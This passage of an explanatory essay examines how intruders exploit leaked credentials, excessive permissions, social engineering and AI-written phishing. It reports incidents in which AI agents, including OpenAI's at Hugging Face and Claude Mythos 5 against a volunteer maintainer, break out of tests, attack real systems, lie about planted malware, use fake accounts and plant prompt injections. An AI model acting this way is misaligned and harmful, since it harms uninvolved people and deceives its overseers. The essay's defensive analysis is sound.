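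Few organizations can impose MFA on their customers as Snowflake did. Verizon examined the cloud accounts of companies' suppliers and found that only 23% of the suppliers had fully fixed missing or badly configured MFA. Suppliers fixed half of the individual MFA problems within a month, but took almost eight months to fix half of the problems with weak passwords and wrong permissions.

### How many exposed keys still work

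GitGuardian publishes the largest regular count of leaked credentials. The company sells tools for finding and managing them, so it benefits when the problem looks big. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), its latest count, reports 28.65 million new "secrets" in public code on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, during 2025, up 34% from 2024. A secret is anything in plain text that grants access when someone uses it, according to GitGuardian's Dwayne McDaniel in SE Radio's *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management* (2026).

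GitGuardian's software scans new public commits, which are the changes programmers save to a repository. Some detectors look for keys with a recognizable format, such as a fixed prefix. Others use machine learning to identify passwords and keys with no fixed format, and a filter removes harmless strings that resemble them. Where a service allows it, GitGuardian tests whether a key still works.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that GitGuardian's count for the previous year is a vendor measurement, not a census, because it depends on what the detectors cover and how they handle duplicates. GitGuardian's own figures show the size of the effect. It originally reported 23.8 million secrets for 2024, but a 34% rise to 28.65 million implies only about 21.4 million for that year. GitGuardian says it reprocessed its older data with a better filter.

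Public commits rose by 43% in 2025, faster than leaked secrets, so the growth in leaks also doesn't show that programmers have become more careless. AI coding tools contributed to the volume and, for a time, raised the leak rate. Commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at about 2.4 times the human rate in August 2025, but by December the two rates were nearly equal.

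Most of the 28.65 million secrets are probably not working keys. In three smaller collections that GitGuardian examined, between 9% and 13% of the secrets passed a test of whether they still worked. The true share may be higher, since many kinds of key have no such test. One of the collections came from malware that had searched nearly 7,000 computers for credentials. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets in it, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

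Leaked keys that work tend to keep working. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested the leaked credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. It reports 66% for keys found in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. If the groups are comparable, owners revoke about a quarter of leaked keys fairly soon and then very few in each following year. GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear of breaking something, since a key may be built into several programs and shared with outside firms. It estimates that about 10% of working keys are low-risk, for example because they open only a test system.

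Attackers use logins they find in public. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used two accounts with publicly exposed logins to relay traffic and store data (GitGuardian, 2026).

Scanning source code more thoroughly would catch only some of these leaks. GitGuardian found that 28% of its customers' incidents in 2025 began entirely outside code, in chat messages, support tickets and shared documents. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites as a visitor's browser would load them. They used a free scanner to find possible keys for 14 services, then tested the keys by sending each service a harmless request, such as asking which account a key belonged to. Of about 2 million candidates, 1,748 were real and active. Most were in scripts sent to the browser, and 62% of the exposures in scripts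 were in the packed files that build tools create, so a scan of the original source code could miss them.

That is a small number for 10 million websites, though it covers only 14 of the 557 credential types the researchers detected. But one key gave root access to several cloud services at a bank that regulators consider critical to the world financial system. Another belonged to a national energy provider and was on the page of an administrative portal. A third gave access to the software of a company that serves a country's major national banks. Buterin's claim is about critical systems like these, whose owners had left working keys on public web pages.

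The keys had been public for 12 months on average. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners, and within two weeks half of the exposed keys had disappeared from the websites. But a key removed from a website still works until someone cancels it, and only 26% of the keys had stopped working by then. About six months after the emails, 660 of the 1,175 keys that had worked on the first day still worked.

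The researchers found these keys with a free tool, so a stronger AI would have no advantage in finding keys like these. A friendly AI could find them just as easily, but finding them would not stop attackers from using them. Some services cancel leaked keys automatically; otherwise the owner has to act.

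## How do settings and access rights turn one foothold into many?

A stolen credential's value to an intruder depends on what its account can do. At Tern, the mailing firm's key should have given access only to a list of appointments, but it gave access to the whole database. In larger organizations, an intruder can often use an account with modest rights to get into a more powerful one, and repeat this until they control everything.

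### Identities, roles and permissions

In a cloud system, an identity is an account that belongs to a person or a program. A permission allows an identity to take one kind of action, such as reading the files in the backup folder. Administrators bundle permissions into roles, such as "billing clerk" or "database administrator", and assign the roles to identities. When a person or program uses an identity to take an action, the provider checks whether one of the identity's roles allows that action.

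One identity can also take on another's rights. Providers allow this so that, for example, a programmer with limited rights can take on an administrator role for an hour to repair a server. The provider checks that the programmer may use the role, then issues a temporary credential with the role's permissions. A thief who has the programmer's login can request the same credential.

The borrowing can also be indirect. If Tern's office manager may edit a script that runs every night with full control of the database, the manager in effect has full control too. Varonis' *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* describes a real case in Google's cloud. Developers there can request cloud resources by writing a file, and a tool called KCC creates them using its own single account, whoever asked. Developers then need no cloud credentials, and the company has one account to control instead of dozens. But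 if that account has rights over the whole organization, a developer with very limited access can use those rights through the tool.

The simplest way is to read another identity's password or key wherever someone has stored it.

### Five accounts at Tern

Suppose Tern has grown and now sends reminders by text message as well. Five of its accounts have the following permissions.

| Account | What it may do | Why Tern allows it |
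| --- | --- | --- |
| Support worker | Edit the text-message program | Dentists keep asking for new wording |
| Text-message program | Read Tern's store of keys | It needs the phone company's key |
| Release program | Replace any program on Tern's servers | Installing new versions is its job |
| Backup program | Take on the administrator role | It must rebuild everything after a disaster |
| Administrator | Do anything | Somebody has to be able to |

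An intruder who has the support worker's password can use each row of the table in turn. The intruder first edits the text-message program so that it copies out the key store, which also contains the release program's key. With that key, the intruder replaces the backup program with one that takes on the administrator role, and now controls all of Tern's servers and records. Security specialists call such a chain an attack path, and this one needs no flaw in any program.

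A reviewer who looked at the five permissions one at a time might approve them all. To find the path, the reviewer has to check whether someone who controls one account could act as another, for every pair of accounts in both directions. That takes *n*(*n* − 1) checks for *n* accounts, or 20 for Tern's five accounts and 999,000 for a company with a thousand. A computer can do that many checks quickly if it has an accurate list of who can do what, but the list changes whenever someone adds a program or stores another key.

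Removing any one link in an attack path blocks that path. If the text-message program could read only the phone company's key, the intruder could send patients strange messages but get no further by this route. Dark Reading's *Pernicious Permissions* (2023) reports a real case in which least privilege helped. An attacker got in through a vulnerable program, obtained temporary credentials and started exploring the victim's cloud, but the company had restricted what the stolen identity could do, which limited the attack.

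Real paths can be as indirect as Tern's. Cloud Security Alliance's *How the Sys:All Loophole Allowed Us to Penetrate GKE Clusters in Production* describes how researchers tested a NASDAQ-listed company. A harmless-looking setting for one group of users exposed cloud keys. The keys opened storage folders, where logs contained a system administrator's credentials.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

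The best-documented recent example is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, whose users share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, with some safeguards switched off. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release as agents, acting without a person directing each step. The agents left their test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have material related to their tasks, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into its production systems, the computers that run the live service.

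Hugging Face published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27, and OpenAI later published its own in a technical report.

The agents started with 14 Hugging Face users' leaked credentials, which one agent found on July 10 in a public dataset on the platform. The credentials let the agents post material as those users but did not give them access to Hugging Face's internal systems. Such leaks are common. Ayrey reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* that a search of every public dataset on the platform found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets.

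The agents needed flaws in code to get inside. Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that users upload, using many copies of a program called a worker. One flaw let a malicious dataset make a worker reveal its private files, including credentials for production systems. Another let the agents run commands on a worker, and they eventually did so on 41 workers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, had described both flaws as ways to run code. The later timeline corrected this for the first flaw, which let the agents get working credentials without running any code on Hugging Face's machines.

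The agents then spread mainly by using access rights and stored keys. Hugging Face runs its service on clusters, which are groups of machines that software called Kubernetes manages together. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) lists the settings that Hugging Face blamed. A worker could obtain its host machine's credentials, which carried more rights than the worker needed. A storage component had permission to start programs anywhere in the cluster, and no rule stopped a new program from taking control of the machine it ran on. The agents used these weaknesses to gain root access to a machine and read one stored secret in the cluster, a single record containing 136 keys.

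The agents did most of the damage with two of those keys. One let them connect their own devices to Hugging Face's internal network. The other belonged to an access broker, a program that connects staff and tools to the company's clusters. Hugging Face had given the broker the same credential for many clusters and had mistakenly attached full administrative rights to it. When the agents used it, they became administrators of two clusters within one second. Datadog Security Labs' *Principals with cluster-admin access to Kubernetes* advises against giving any person or program the equivalent standard role, because it allows unlimited control of a cluster.

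According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

The table sorts the main steps by the weakness that made each one possible. "Exposed credential" includes passwords and keys that the agents could read only after they had broken in.

| Step | Weakness | What would have blocked it |
| --- | --- | --- |
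| Posting as 14 users | Exposed credential | Canceling the leaked credentials |
| Reading a worker's private files | Flaw in code | A patch |
| Running commands on workers | Flaw in code | A patch |
| Getting a machine's credentials from a worker | Setting | Blocking workers from requesting them |
| Taking control of the machine | Setting | A narrower role and a rule against such programs |
| Reading an internal database | Exposed credential | A password that expires quickly |
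| Reading 136 keys at once | Setting | Separate stores with separate access rights |
| Joining the internal network | Exposed credential | A key that works only from approved machines |
| Becoming administrator of several clusters | Setting | A different credential for each cluster, with limited rights |
| Issuing valid identity tokens | Exposed credential | Keeping the signing key where no worker can read it |

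The last row involves the key that creates digital signatures for Hugging Face's identity tokens. Hugging Face's systems accept a token if it has the right signature, so once the agents found the key, they could issue themselves new tokens. Hugging Face had to replace the key because canceling the old tokens would not have stopped the agents.

Some rows could go under a different heading. The administrator row, for example, involves both a stolen key and the excessive rights attached to it. I classed it as a setting because an attacker could have done far less with a stolen key that had narrow rights.

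Hugging Face and OpenAI differ on how far the agents got. According to Delinea's summary of Hugging Face's account, the agents reached most of the clusters that accepted the shared credential. OpenAI describes administrator-level access to one connected cluster, partly limited to listing what was there, and control of a machine in another. The accounts also differ on how the forged tokens were used. Delinea reports that Hugging Face saw them used only to read the agents' own datasets, while OpenAI's later report describes an agent using one to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account.

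The known damage was small for such wide access. According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected to the tests. OpenAI says they also downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) notes that the agents also had permission to change some of Hugging Face's code, although the company found no unauthorized changes in anything it released. An intruder with other aims could have done much more damage with the same rights.

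### What a perfect scan would have stopped

Suppose a perfect scanner had found every flaw in Hugging Face's dataset processing, including flaws in the outside software it relied on, and Hugging Face had patched them all by July 10. The agents could still have posted datasets under 14 other people's names, but the workers would have processed those datasets safely. That would have closed the agents' route into production and prevented every later step that started from a worker.

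This is good evidence for Buterin's side. Only two of the ten steps in the table used flaws in code, but those two mattered more because most of the other eight depended on them. Some commentary plays this down. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* concludes that the failure was in identities, not code. Delinea, which sells tools for managing access, describes ten of the twelve steps in its account as reading credentials, but its own labels mark only four as reads and one as running code. Both conclusions fit how the agents spread, but not how they got in.

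It is unknown whether the agents would have found another entrance, but they were persistent. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions. In a passage reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, it says that most led nowhere, but that the agents kept returning to earlier leads and switching methods when something blocked them.

The perfect code scan would still have left the 136 keys in one place, the broker's credential with full rights on many clusters, and the workers able to obtain their machines' credentials. A scan that included settings files might have flagged some of these problems, but only if it could tell how much access the broker needed. Everywan notes that the shared credential was not the result of a vulnerability. Anyone who got into a worker another way, such as with an engineer's stolen login, could have used the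 same path.

Other intruders have taken such routes without needing a flaw in the victim's code to get in. In October 2026 an attacker used Zeabur's own leaked credentials to enter the company, which runs other firms' software. Heaton (2026), in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*, reports that the attacker read about 3.2 million stored settings, of the kind customers use to store passwords and keys, from 321,810 accounts. Zeabur's administrator tokens never expired, and the company, which is now closing down, had overlooked them when it replaced credentials after a breach in August.

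Intruders can also gain their first foothold by deceiving someone. In May 2025, intruders tricked an employee who ran the cloud systems at BitoPro, a Taiwanese cryptocurrency exchange. They stole session tokens and used them to take on privileged roles. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says they then planted scripts that made fraudulent transfers look like routine operations.

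Leaked keys can give direct access to a Kubernetes cluster. *OWASP Top 10 Kubernetes Security Risks Explained* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that GitGuardian's researchers reached 44 active clusters using leaked secrets, 30% of which had been exposed for more than two years.

Limiting what attackers can do once inside a system deserves as much attention as keeping them out. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker gains a foothold in a given year, and *q* the chance that a foothold leads to full control. The chance that an attacker gains full control is then *p* × *q*. If Mandiant's shares for 2025 applied and no attacker switched to another route, perfect patching would lower *p* by 32% in general but by only 6% in the cloud. Halving *q* would halve the risk from every kind of foothold.

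The calculation is rough. It assumes that all footholds are equally likely to lead to full control, and it ignores that patching also lowers *q*, because some intruders exploit further flaws once inside.

The Hugging Face case also comes close to testing a lower *q*. One GPT-5.6 agent got onto a different worker and obtained temporary credentials for that worker's machine. According to OpenAI, these let the agent look up the machine and the worker, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. The agent had exploited the same flaw as the others but got much less from it. Elsewhere the limits only partly worked. Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on stores of credentials and cluster keys, Dubach reports, but the agents still read the secret containing 136 keys.

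Even with perfect access rights, the code flaws would still have given the agents control of a worker, along with whatever data and credentials it needed for its job.

### Why excessive rights last

Organizations routinely break the principle of least privilege, even though it is old and widely accepted. One reason is that granting broad rights is easier than setting each permission correctly. Jeff Geerling's *Everyone might be a cluster-admin in your Kubernetes cluster* describes teams that gave a program full administrative rights for this reason. It also describes a tool whose installation instructions gave those rights to every program in the cluster's default area, without telling the person installing it.

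Access rights also accumulate. Everywan describes a hypothetical team that puts three keys in one store and has 136 there three years later, though no single addition looks like a decision to make the whole company's security depend on that store.

Someone who gives a program too few rights soon finds out, because the program stops working, someone complains and an administrator fixes it the same day. A program with too many rights still works, so nobody has a reason to check them until an intruder uses them. Removing a right later is also risky, because some forgotten program may depend on it. Owners hesitate to cancel leaked keys for the same reason.

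### The files Anthropic left public

Sometimes a bad setting exposes information without any intrusion. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could fetch them. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune report, traces the exposure to the system Anthropic used to publish its website. The system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and it served files without requiring a login. Anthropic had apparently forgotten to restrict some of the files.

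Most of the files were things like unused images and logos. Others described a private retreat for chief executives and a model that Anthropic had not announced. Fortune (2026) reported that a draft blog post named the model as Claude Mythos and warned of its cybersecurity risks. Soon afterward, the model found hundreds of flaws in Firefox.

Anthropic blamed the exposure on "human error in the CMS configuration" (the settings of its content management system) and said its own AI tools were not involved. It closed off the files after Fortune contacted it. The company also said the material did not involve customer data, its AI systems or its core infrastructure, so the exposure gave nobody a foothold and is not a counterexample to Buterin's claim about critical systems. It does show that a company with one of the best flaw-finding models can still get a basic setting wrong.

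Making uploads private by default would probably have prevented it. When uploads are public by default, forgetting to restrict a file exposes it without anyone noticing. Forgetting to make a private file public would have left a picture missing from a web page, and someone would have fixed it.

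## How do attackers get people to let them in?

Every company has to give people access when it hires staff, replaces forgotten passwords, connects new apps or accepts changes to its software. Each time, somebody has to decide whether the request is genuine, and an attacker who deceives that person gets access through the normal process. If Tern's office manager reads the six-digit code to the caller, the login system is working as designed when it lets the caller in.

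### Five procedures that attackers abuse

Phishing emails exploit people's habit of following a link and logging in. An attacker emails an employee to say that a document needs a signature, and includes a link to a copy of the company's login page. The employee enters a password and an MFA code, and the attacker's software passes both to the real page before the code expires. Both are correct, so the real page opens a session for the attacker even though its code has no defect.

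Some attackers call a company's help desk and abuse its procedure for resetting access. Employees forget passwords and lose phones, so a company needs a way to restore access for people who can't prove their identity as usual. Expert Insights' *Attackers Are Calling, Not Clicking* (2026) describes attackers who posed as employees and asked help desks to reset passwords or change multi-factor authentication (MFA) settings. If the help desk registers the caller's phone, the attacker can pass the MFA check at every later login. Mandiant has seen the group Scattered Spider use help desks this way to get into companies' cloud services.

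An attacker can also ask an employee to approve an app. If the scheduling app that Tern's office manager approved had belonged to a thief, approving it would have given the thief access to the company calendar. The calendar service can check that the manager is allowed to grant access, but not whether the manager knows who will use it.

Some attackers get hired. North Korean IT workers apply for remote jobs under false identities, and the employer then gives them an account and access, as it would any new hire. They are hard to notice because their logins are genuine and much of their activity is the job itself. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, these workers went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for intrusions in general.

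The slowest method targets the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Many companies depend on projects that have only one or two of these maintainers. Anyone can propose a change, called a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the program. An attacker can do useful work until the maintainer trusts them, or use several fake accounts to complain until the maintainer gives in. The website that hosts the project is working as intended when it publishes whatever the maintainer approves.

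### The Salesforce calls of 2025

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes a campaign by a criminal group that Google and Mandiant track as UNC6040. Its callers posed as IT support and often phoned English-speaking branches of multinational companies. They wanted the customer records these companies kept in Salesforce.

Salesforce makes a program called Data Loader, which moves large numbers of records in or out of a customer's account. An employee connects a copy of the program by entering a code on a settings page. The caller guided the employee to that page and supplied a code that connected a copy the attackers controlled, often a modified version. Some attackers named it "My Ticket Portal" to match their story about a support ticket. The attackers also asked some employees for the passwords and MFA codes needed to complete the connection.

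The attackers could then search and copy the company's Salesforce records, and they usually started immediately. They also used passwords from the calls or from fake login pages to get into other services, such as Microsoft 365. Demands for bitcoin followed, sometimes months later. One company noticed the copying and cut off access after losing about 10% of the data. Google was also a victim of similar activity in June 2025, when the attackers took business names and contact details from one of its Salesforce systems.

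In every case Google observed, the attackers manipulated employees rather than exploiting a vulnerability in Salesforce. The measure most likely to have stopped them is restricting who can connect new apps. Salesforce customers can reserve that right for a few administrators and keep a list of approved apps. An employee without the right couldn't connect the program, even if they believed the caller. Google also recommends accepting connections only from the company's own network addresses, which would have blocked many of these attackers because they connected through a commercial VPN.

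Attackers could still try to deceive the administrators who approve apps. But a company can train five administrators much more thoroughly than five thousand employees, and it can require two administrators to approve each app.

### Logins that nobody can read out, and calling back

Companies can also make logins harder to give away. A passkey or a physical security key holds a secret that never leaves the employee's device. At each login, the browser sends the website's address to the device, which produces a reply that works only for that site. A copy of the login page has a different address, so an attacker who runs one can't use the reply on the real site. The employee also has no code to read out to an attacker who calls.

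The best-known evidence comes from Google, which told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring security keys. Google was reporting on itself, but it is a large and attractive target. Its loss in the Salesforce campaign suggests that security keys don't stop every attack, since an employee who has logged in securely can still connect a malicious app.

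A help desk can also undo the protection if it lets employees who lose their keys register new ones by phone, because an impostor can make the same request. The usual remedy is a call-back rule, under which staff hang up and call the person back on a number from the company directory. An employee who did this during the Salesforce campaign would have reached the real IT department, which knew nothing about the ticket. Expert Insights considers phone resets one of the few areas where a policy decision alone can meaningfully reduce risk.

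It offers no measurements, though, and the case for call-backs rests mainly on logic. A caller's voice and story matter much less if the confirmation comes from someone else. The rule fails if the attacker has also taken over the employee's phone number, or if the help desk makes an exception because the caller sounds like an angry chief executive in a hurry. A more persuasive AI would probably help attackers most by getting people to make exceptions.

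### Experiments with AI-written phishing

Phishing Tackle, a security training company, points out that attackers used to save carefully researched messages for people like finance directors and system administrators, because each message took time to prepare. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) tested whether AI removes that limit. The study's software started with only people's email addresses. It searched for each address, collected public information about the person, and had a language model write a message tailored to them.

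*AI Spear Phishing Tested* (Fame Systems, 2026) reports an experiment on about 7,700 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Personalized messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each, so an attacker could write to all 7,700 employees for around $230. After clicking, a victim still has to enter a password or approve something before the attacker gets in, but the attacker may need only one employee out of thousands. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, advises organizations to assume that personalized phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, and to contain the damage.

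*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts in a smaller experiment, which divided 101 participants into four groups. Of those who got ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails that human experts tailored to the recipient, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote alone, and 56% for emails that AI wrote with human help. The AI tool profiled its targets accurately in 88% of cases.

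If the groups were about equal in size, each had only about 25 people. The gap between 12% and 54% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between AI and the experts. It is also weak evidence about today's models. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* is a preprint from December 2024, so the AI that matched the experts is at least two years old.

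Adding personal details to an email helps an attacker only if the details are correct. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge emails written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The emails had four levels of personal detail. The lowest mentioned only the recipient's workplace, and each higher level added more: first a name and job title, then job responsibilities, then a coworker and a shared project. Across 1,436 ratings, the odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each level, which implies odds about 2.1 times as high (1.28³) at the highest level as at the lowest.

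Participants knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do, so these are not real click rates. Their explanations are more useful. Details that fit their daily work made a message believable, while a wrong detail or a request through the wrong channel made participants suspicious. As messages became more personal, participants who did not want to click became less likely to report them and more likely to delete them. A security team might therefore get fewer warnings about the most personal attacks.

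In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people likewise found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from a public collection. Spoken deception is harder to test, because a realistic test means pressuring someone during a live call. Participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) heard only the openings of scam calls, and knew that some of the voices were artificial. This design can measure how well people recognize an AI voice, but not whether they would give the caller a password.

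### Mythos 5 and the volunteer maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive real people without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. According to its *Incident Report*, in 10 of the 122 runs agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, some against real people. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19.

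In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then guessed that the simulated target used software from GitHub and searched for the project. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent chose myNetwork, partly because the project developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in the test network's records. The developer had nothing to do with the test.

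The agent created a GitHub account and submitted a pull request, claiming that it fixed a crash. The change contained a dropper, a program that installs other malicious software. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas spotted the dropper and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied the accusation, altered the code, and said the malicious part was left over from private testing.

The agent then opened another account, posed as a user of the software, and said it had reviewed the code and found no malware. According to AISI's summary of its reasoning, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting so that the comment would look independent. It used the original account to thank the new one for verifying the code. It also sent emails under invented names to press for the change.

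The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. But AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. It also warns against generalizing from a few events under unusual conditions. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible within the rules, and it is unclear when the agent thought the people were real.

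*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the incident for AISI without internet access, with up to 16 added pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every observed replay, even though it usually answered correctly when asked separately whether an attack would harm a real person.

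The researchers also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. No other model did so in more than 8%. When Mythos 5 did not try, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email address or pass GitHub's sign-up test, so these routine checks seem to offer some protection. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

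Newer Claude models rarely or never went that far. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests better training may be part of the reason, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized that they were being tested.

### What took two years at XZ Utils

People had used the same combination of a helpful contributor and fake supporters before. For years, one unpaid developer maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending patches. In 2022, other accounts, probably fake, complained that the maintainer was too slow and needed help, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer.

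In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions of XZ Utils, a compression tool, with a hidden way in that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it that March after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. Most servers had not yet received the new versions.

The Mythos 5 episode lasted about a day and a half, and the agent's account had no record of useful work to earn the maintainer's trust. But an AI could build such a record. An agent calling itself Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects within two weeks in February 2026, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Several maintainers merged its changes without knowing it was an AI. In the simulations in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs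 Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026), GPT-6 Astra sometimes submitted harmless contributions before a malicious one, much as Jia Tan had.

The blog post *an ai agent submitted code to fedora* (2026) claims that preparation like XZ's now takes a long weekend, which is probably too strong. AI can write two years' worth of patches in a weekend, but a maintainer can still refuse to share control with someone who began contributing only days ago. Persistence can work faster when the goal is to get a single change accepted. In the case the post describes, an agent answered every objection to a faulty patch for the installer of Fedora, a version of Linux, until a maintainer merged it. The patch stayed in a released version for seven days.

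Code scanning helps more against this method than against a phone call, because the attacker eventually has to submit malicious code. A scanner could have flagged the dropper in myNetwork. The XZ backdoor would have been harder to catch. Jia Tan disguised part of the attack as test data and put the script that activated it only in the packaged release, so a scan of the public repository would have missed the script.

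### Deceiving an AI assistant

Mythos 5 also tried to deceive the same developer's AI coding assistant by hiding instructions for it in a bug report on another of the developer's projects. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into something that an AI will read, such as an email, a web page or a document. Suppose Tern's office manager has an AI assistant that reads incoming mail and can open patient records. A stranger could send an email with a hidden request to forward those records. If the assistant obeyed, it would be using access that Tern had deliberately given it.

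Language models have this weakness because they receive their owner's instructions and the stranger's email as text, and have to determine which parts to follow. Developers train models to ignore orders in material the models are only supposed to read, and add filters that look for such orders. These measures make attacks harder, but neither guarantees protection.

The instructions an owner gives an AI agent also affect how easily attackers can fool it. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested AI agents that handle email and found that they could miss phishing more than 97% of the time when researchers chose the worst standing instructions. People fail in about 9% to 20% of controlled simulations. This compares the agents' worst case with ordinary human performance, but it suggests that a badly configured assistant can be much easier to fool than an employee.

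The more dependable defenses assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed. If an AI assistant reads email from strangers, its owner can block it from sending files outside the company, though this makes it less useful. The owner can also require a person to approve risky actions, but this depends on that person still reading requests carefully after seeing dozens that day.

### Buterin's adviser

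Buterin expects AI to help people resist persuasion as well as to persuade them. In *My response to AI 2027*, he proposes that everyone have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them, so that a superhuman persuader would face a person advised by an AI only slightly weaker than itself. He cites Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that examines messages on the user's phone. He admits that it would be very difficult to get everyone to adopt such tools quickly, but thinks it may be enough to protect the people who make the important decisions, including politicians, civil servants and some programmers. For break-ins, the equivalent people would include help desk staff, administrators and maintainers.

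A weaker adviser could be enough, because it doesn't have to win an argument with the attacker if it can check a fact, such as whether the IT department opened a ticket. The student who warned about myNetwork told Reuters that the replies from the two accounts had raised doubts about the warning. The student then ran the code in an isolated environment and, with Claude's help, confirmed that it was malicious. This is close to what Buterin has in mind, but it is a single case, and the student was already suspicious before asking an AI.

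Controlled evidence is limited. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), participants watched a video of a scam call from a fake prosecutor, and some received AI warnings during the call. This setup is useful for comparing warnings, but it doesn't test whether people would hang up on a real caller. For email, Heiding's team tested AI models as phishing detectors on 363 phishing messages and 18 legitimate ones. That is too few legitimate messages to estimate well how often the models would raise false alarms, which matters because people tend to ignore a detector that raises them constantly. In its 2024 preprint, the team concluded that language models increase attackers' incentives far more than they help defenders.

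The adviser also has to read or hear what the attacker says, which exposes it to prompt injection. And it would have trouble with a patient attacker. An adviser checking Jia Tan's early patches would have seen mostly useful work. To advise the maintainer against sharing control, it would have had to distrust a volunteer who had so far done nothing obviously wrong.

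## Which routes do AI attackers take?

AI models that have broken into real organizations mostly used weak passwords, insecure settings and well-known techniques. In a simulated network where nobody had planted a way in, the strongest models got in by doing original security research. The evidence comes from a handful of cases, nearly all of them tests, and the testers gave the models very different tasks.

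### Three companies that Claude entered during tests

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained access to the real systems of three outside organizations. Four of the six runs involved the same organization.

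The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides secret information, the flag, on another machine and the model has to break in and fetch it. Anthropic told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where to look for the flag. The models reached the internet because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to it. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, while CyberScoop's *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests* attributes the setup error to Irregular. Both companies are security-minded and were responsible for the machines, but neither noticed the error until the review.

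In the four runs against one victim, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked that instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

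Claude Mythos 5 reached a victim it had no information about. In its fictional target's files, the model found setup instructions telling new programmers to install a certain package, a ready-made piece of software, from PyPI, the public collection of Python software where anyone can publish. No package with that name existed. Mythos 5 inferred that if it published one, the target's machines would install whatever it contained.

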